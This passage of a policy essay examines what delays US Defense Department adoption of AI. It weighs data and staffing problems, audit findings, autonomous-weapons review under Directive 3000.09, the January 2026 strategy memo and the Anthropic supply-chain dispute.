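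Even that effort covered only some conditions. Maven's images came largely from deserts in Africa and the Middle East, and a former official said that the model performed worse on images with snow. DoD may have to fight in places where it has collected few images, and it can gather some kinds of data only during a war. This part of the delay comes from how machine learning works, so even with better contracts or looser ethics rules, someone would still have to label images from new conditions. A chatbot built on a commercial language model needs less of this work because the model is already trained.

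DoD is more responsible for problems with data ownership and access. A contractor may own data that the government needs, or one part of DoD may hold data that another can't use. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out what rights they needed, and still wanted more training afterward. Some maintenance teams keep their records with pen and paper, while others use software that may not be compatible. Classification also limits access, although a program can sometimes separate out the unclassified data and let a company work with it on the company's own computers.

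Craig Martell, who led the CDAO when Allen was writing, called "driving high quality data" his top priority. He wanted the office to help the rest of DoD build labeled datasets that it could hand to industry. His office also oversaw responsible AI, so his choice of data is weak evidence that data was a bigger obstacle than ethics. But he was describing his plans, and his top priority wasn't necessarily the cause of the longest delays.

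### Staffing

A shortage of experts can slow the other steps. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's April 2026 review said they had too little access to people such as data scientists and software engineers, whom they need to write requirements and judge bids. Officials on one cybersecurity project said the shortage had delayed their purchasing, but they worked for the Department of Homeland Security, not the military.

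In December 2023 GAO reported that DoD couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills, so it couldn't properly forecast how many people it would need. DoD had defined some AI roles but had not put anyone in charge of the remaining work, which included marking those roles in its personnel databases.

GAO made three recommendations and has closed none, though it considers one partly addressed. DoD planned to mark the roles by September 2026 and finish defining the workforce by March 2027, but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further update as of September 2025.

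The CSIS study describes staffing problems that relate more directly to the delays people complain about than an incomplete list of staff does. Some new experts waited more than a year for the security clearances they needed to do their jobs. One specialist with a doctorate supervised more than 40 people and so had many performance reviews to write. Another organization hired a developer to build AI, then assigned that person to oversee contractors on the grounds that "the government doesn't write code". One military program manager said that nearly all the government staff who knew enough to question vendors were leaving for industry.

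### Unclear responsibilities and the limits of the audits

In March 2022 GAO found that DoD had not clearly defined which organizations were responsible for what in AI. DoD has since satisfied six of the report's seven recommendations, but not the one about those responsibilities.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) describes the resulting confusion over responsibilities. The CDAO and DoD's chief information officer disagreed about what counted as "digital infrastructure", and so about who was in charge of it. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged to form the CDAO. The office's charter missed its June 2022 deadline, which officials blamed on the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policy.

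DoD issued the charter in November 2024, 29 months late. It moved the CDAO in August 2025 and had to revise the charter again. Officials expect to finish that revision and a companion directive on responsibilities by April 2027.

The charter's delay is one of the few in these audits that can be measured in months, but it shows only that a document was late. The inspector general concluded only that DoD "may not be" getting the full benefits of AI. The CDAO replied that DoD's division into separate organizations explained this better than the lack of an implementation plan. The inspector general declined to adopt that explanation because it had gathered no evidence on it.

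None of the audits ranks the causes of delay or measures how long each one holds up a military AI system. In February 2022 GAO listed long acquisition processes, staff shortages and a lack of usable training data, without ranking them. The April 2026 review includes an estimate that a contract can take two years to award, but the estimate came from leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs, not the military. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety and warns that they don't represent AI purchases in general.

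Congress asked for most of these audits, and each one addresses a particular question. A workforce audit will find workforce problems, but it won't show whether contracts or ethics reviews cause more delay. Ethics review isn't among the six areas in the April 2026 review, but that review was about difficulties in acquiring AI, and GAO examined DoD's responsible-AI policy in a separate report that October.

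Progress on GAO's recommendations is also a poor measure of how quickly DoD adopts AI. In 2022, GAO recommended that DoD develop a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. DoD later stopped supporting the platform, and GAO closed the recommendation because DoD had produced a roadmap and adopted alternatives. Closing it was reasonable, but doesn't show that anyone received a working system sooner.

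The inspector general had also planned to assess how well the CDAO buys and develops AI. The evaluators dropped that half of the work after finding the strategy and policy unfinished, and said they would consider it for a future evaluation.

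## How much delay do responsible-AI requirements cause?

DoD's five ethical principles are too general to hold up a program by themselves. Any delay has to come from the work of applying them. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six "foundational tenets" for that work:

- **Governance:** DoD and its components set up bodies and processes to oversee AI.
- **Warfighter trust:** troops get training, and testers check systems before and during use.
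- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** programs manage risks from design through to retirement.
- **Requirements validation:** the documents that define what a system must do include responsible AI.
- **Ecosystem:** DoD works with industry, universities and allies.
- **Workforce:** DoD trains and keeps people who understand the subject.

A 2022 plan, known as the Pathway, turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices across the department. According to GAO, the plan was meant to develop the tools, processes and resources needed to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life. One of the first tasks DoD finished was having its components, such as the military services and defense agencies, appoint responsible-AI leads.

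Headquarters does most of this work, so the burden on a program manager depends largely on the component. The manager of a target-recognition program might have to write reliability and monitoring into the requirements, record where the training data came from, test the system in realistic conditions and give operators a way to switch it off. A competent manager would do much of that without an ethics policy. The CDAO provides guidance for the components to carry out, whereas a program needs an authorizing official's signature before its software can run.

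### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Some weapons do need approval from senior officials. DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, called this "a huge bureaucratic lift" in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024).

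The directive bans nothing, and it exempts some systems from review, such as those that defend a base against many missiles at once. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that senior officials can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. But the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a weapon to go through review again if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside what officials originally approved. A team that often retrains its model would have to keep judging whether the weapon was still within that approval.

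In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a DoD spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons with DefenseScoop, although one said that reviews under the new version had started (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Nobody seems to have published how many systems the review has approved, stopped or delayed, or how long the delays lasted.

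Congress should now know more than the public, because DoD must send it a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The report must list approvals and waivers with their dates, according to the text of the law in the legislation database AGORA. A later law also requires DoD to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver and give its reasons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These lists may still not show how long reviews take, because an approval date doesn't show when the program first asked for approval.

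### How widely DoD applies the policy

GAO's October 2026 study is the best public evidence on what happens in practice. GAO surveyed 10 components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI use case between June 12 and August 14, 2025. GAO warns that 10 cases can't represent the whole Defense Department.

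Four respondents said that no requirements for their use case matched the responsible-AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Nine components had set up, or started to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps toward actual oversight activities.

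DoD's central management of responsible AI was also weak. DoD had authorized 10 responsible-AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still unfinished. The working council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again. DoD agreed with GAO's recommendations to issue a charter and address the staffing shortage.

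A policy applied this thinly seems unlikely to be the main thing slowing military AI. If nothing in a system's requirements matches the tenets, satisfying the tenets probably didn't take long. AI projects across DoD also continued after the council stopped.

But the figures don't prove that the policy causes no delay. A staff shortage can speed up a process if people skip the work, but it slows the process down when everyone has to wait for a signature. ATOs take so long partly because authorizing officials have too few staff. A long queue seems unlikely at the responsible-AI division, which mainly supports other offices, but the senior review of weapons depends on a few very busy people.

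Neglecting the policy can also cause delays. Officials at four components told GAO they had run into problems during the council's break that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting other components' practices while it was building its own governance structure. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems. If people still have to follow a policy, leaving its support office empty may be slower than either staffing the office or scrapping the policy. But GAO was examining implementation and oversight, and these complaints include no estimates of time lost.

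### Delays that staffing figures miss

Someone who blames ethics for the delay can accept everything GAO found. They can argue that the delay comes mostly from cautious testers, lawyers and commanders who have never dealt with the responsible-AI division, and from projects that nobody proposes because the approvals look too difficult.

Some evidence supports that last effect. Horowitz said that confusion inside DoD was widespread before the 2023 revision, and that some people thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons altogether. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had described the same problem in 2022. An engineer who drops an idea because it seems to be banned leaves no record of a delay. So the 2019 statement that no weapon had needed senior review is ambiguous. The review may have caused no delay because DoD had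 no use for such weapons yet, or it may have discouraged people from developing them.

The revision added a flowchart and a working group to answer questions, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it had turned a vague process into a usable one. But it didn't end the uncertainty, and in July 2026 Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

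Testing can take far longer than any of the CDAO's paperwork. Steckler describes the Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but six years of development and of operational and safety assessments followed before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. Autonomy makes testing even more demanding, because testers also need to know whether a machine will avoid civilians and work safely near friendly troops.

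Most of that testing would remain if DoD abolished its responsible-AI policy. Federal law requires DoD to test weapons under realistic combat conditions, whether or not they use AI. The laws of war also predate the policy, and Horowitz noted that DoD is legally required to comply with them when it develops and fields any weapon. Measuring the delay the policy causes would therefore mean comparing the testing and legal review an AI system gets now with what it would get under those older rules alone. Nobody seems to have measured that difference.

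Legal caution can also slow the use of a weapon that troops already have. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. These waits occur after a weapon is fielded, but they could still weaken demand for AI, because a commander who expects to wait an hour for permission gains little from software that finds a target a few minutes sooner.

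The Replicator initiative is a reason to doubt that ethical caution is the main cause of delay. DoD launched it in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. If ethics were the main obstacle, officials involved should have mentioned it, but the two whom Steckler interviewed blamed bureaucracy. The military services controlled the money and insisted on existing contracting arrangements, a committee of their officers chose the aircraft, and two separate offices managed the Switchblade, the main drone DoD bought. Steckler also blames weak manufacturing capacity.

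Two interviews are limited evidence, and Replicator may have avoided the hardest ethical questions. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so many may not have needed senior review. If officials chose simpler drones partly to avoid that review, the directive affected what they bought without causing visible delay, though Steckler's account doesn't suggest they did so.

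### What the January 2026 strategy changed

Even Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who might be expected to make the bluntest case against responsible AI, doesn't name ethics rules among the "blockers" in his January 9 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). The memo lists data sharing, authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing and certification, contracting, and hiring, followed by "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which could include ethics rules.

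He discusses responsible AI separately, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He objects to models with ideological "tuning" that distorts their answers, and to suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. He orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days and to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo. His complaints are about what models will say and do, and he never writes that responsible-AI reviews take too long.

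The memo favors speed over caution in general. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and tells officials to approach risk tradeoffs as if the country were at war. He seems to think DoD has been too cautious. But the specific causes of delay he lists are mostly acquisition problems, broadly defined, plus testing.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering and can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The board could in principle waive much of what the ethical principles, the tenets and Directive 3000.09 require, because DoD wrote them. It can't waive the color-of-money rules, the requirement for realistic weapons testing or the information security law behind the ATO, because Congress wrote those, but it can raise problems with them to senior leaders.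 Over time, statutes should therefore account for more of the remaining delay, even if ethics rules once contributed.

A list of the board's waivers would be some of the best evidence available, since it would show which rules program managers most wanted to avoid. The memo doesn't require the board to publish one, but it does require the CDAO to track how quickly the strategy's seven main projects deploy AI and to report the results monthly to senior officials.

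In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, was still saying that ATOs could take up to two years. An approval that had taken two years by then must have started by mid-2024, long before the memo, so his remark can't show how the new strategy's looser ethics rules affected waiting times.

DoD also changed so many other things around the same time that, if systems do start arriving faster, it will be very hard to tell which change was responsible. The same memo pushed for faster ATOs, easier access to data and quicker hiring. In May 2025 DoD had ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its testing office, and it had since abolished its formal requirements process. Then, in June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

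DoD did not remove all the ethics rules. The Trump administration kept Directive 3000.09, although Steckler notes that the directive was due for updates by September 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June a Senate committee backed rules that stress human judgment while urging DoD to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

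### Limits set by suppliers

A vendor's ethics policy, like DoD's own, can get in the way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, did not let DoD use them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and it refused. He formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and three days later DoD's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

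The military adopted Claude despite Anthropic's limits on its use. DoD began using it in connection with operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Steckler, an official said that adding Claude to Maven raised the number of targets it processed from 1,000 a day to 5,000. The dispute therefore threatened to take away a tool that troops already had. The length of any delay depends on how quickly DoD can replace it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic wanted, but an ATO covers particular software, so a different model may need new security approval.

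This delay is hard to assign to either side of the debate. Anthropic's reasons were ethical, but the immediate disagreement was over a contract term, and DoD chose to exclude the product when it couldn't get the term it wanted. Under the counterfactual test, either Anthropic dropping its limits or DoD accepting them would have avoided the disruption, but neither change would have sped up DoD's internal reviews.

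The courts have considered whether DoD acted lawfully, not whether the limits slowed it down. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld DoD's exclusion of Anthropic, two to one. The majority found that DoD had excluded the company for refusing a term DoD considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product.

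In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a separate designation, made under a different law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

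### Whether safeguards speed up adoption

GAO and Steckler agree with Kane and Chaudhry that adoption depends on trust. GAO writes that DoD must develop AI responsibly so that troops can "quickly and confidently adopt it", and Steckler would modernize testing and oversight instead of eliminating them.

His best example comes from his own time in Army aviation. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took a long time to launch and couldn't handle the weather that Apaches flew in. Units began leaving the drones behind when they went to war because they had more reliable alternatives, yet the Army kept the program going until 2025. If success is measured only by deliveries, the Army fielded the Shadow successfully. The Switchblade had a similar problem. DoD fielded it fairly quickly, but limited early testing left it unprepared for jamming in Ukraine.

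These cases support testing equipment before buying a lot of it. They are weaker evidence for the rest of responsible AI, such as minimizing bias or making a model's workings traceable, because the drones failed for ordinary practical reasons. GAO's survey is also a problem for the policy's defenders. If four of the 10 systems had no requirements matching the tenets, the policy can't have done much to build trust in those four or to delay them.
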